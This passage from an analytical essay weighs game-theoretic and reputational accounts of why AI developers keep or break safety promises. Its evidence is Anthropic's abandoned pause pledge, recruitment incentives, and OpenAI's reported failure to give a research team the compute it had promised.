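In his April 2026 essay on the policy, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. This is a reputational incentive, since a critic is offering to restore some trust in return for conduct that an opportunist would find expensive. The six-week delay may be too short to meet his terms, though it could become longer.

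### Recruits as enforcers

Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic, which could spread good practices without sanctions. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practices those recruits cited. He has sometimes seen the same thing with customers and the press, and compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

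If Amodei is right, companies that care only about hiring will adopt good practices and will be afraid to drop them while their rivals keep them. This requires no disposition to honour agreements. However, the evidence is his own impression, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism in general, though he worries that some candidates' praise is insincere.

Competition for staff also has limits as a way to hold companies to their promises. Candidates can compare what companies do now, such as whether they publish safety reports, more easily than what they will do in a crisis. They can also reward a practice only if some employer offers it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, competition for staff would have hurt it most if a rival of similar standing had kept a firmer one. But every leading company reserved the right to respond to the others, so recruits had less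 reason to prefer any of them on this point. A race to the top in promises can therefore stall once the leader retreats, even if each company still competes for staff who care about safety.

### Which facts separate the accounts

Much of the record is consistent with every account of why developers keep or break promises. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, but they were already in place and its customers and staff could partly observe them, so opportunists and constrained maximisers would both have kept them. OpenAI's restraint in September is also consistent with every account, because an unreliable model was bad for business as well as dangerous.

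Anthropic's change of policy is strong evidence against the version of the disposition account in which the company would keep its word whatever the consequences. It is weaker evidence against Gauthier's theory, because a constrained maximiser may refuse to hold back alone if it thinks of the pledge as an offer to its rivals. The 2023 footnote makes it hard to read the pledge as such an offer, since Anthropic had said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. But if Anthropic expected a pause of several years, keeping the pledge might have left it worse off than never making it, and Gauthier's later version of the theory would then also allow it to break the pledge. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the pledge had gained for Anthropic in staff and goodwill.

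In the simplest version of the reputation account, an opportunist would have kept the pledge on paper, and collected the trust it earned, until the day it had to pause. Anthropic's early announcement is hard to explain this way, because the company gave up that trust before it had to. Karnofsky's description suggests a self-interested explanation, though. The pledge was already distorting the company's planning, and he thought abandoning it at the last moment would send a much worse signal.

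OpenAI's reported failure to give a research team the computing power it had promised is the clearest evidence against a disposition to keep agreements. The researchers had done their part, and the promise did not depend on what rivals did. They also knew the company's leaders well, so FDT would have supported keeping the promise. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI's leaders at the time did not act as constrained maximisers or FDT agents would. The repeated-game account can explain the breach by supposing that the company valued the computing power more than the team, but that explanation would fit any breach unless someone estimates those values independently.

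There is no record of a developer keeping a promise that required a large sacrifice when nobody could have rewarded it for doing so or punished it for failing to. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a case, so the absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead could provide a test. The promise would apply when competitors had the least power to respond, and Anthropic itself would decide whether its lead was large enough to count.
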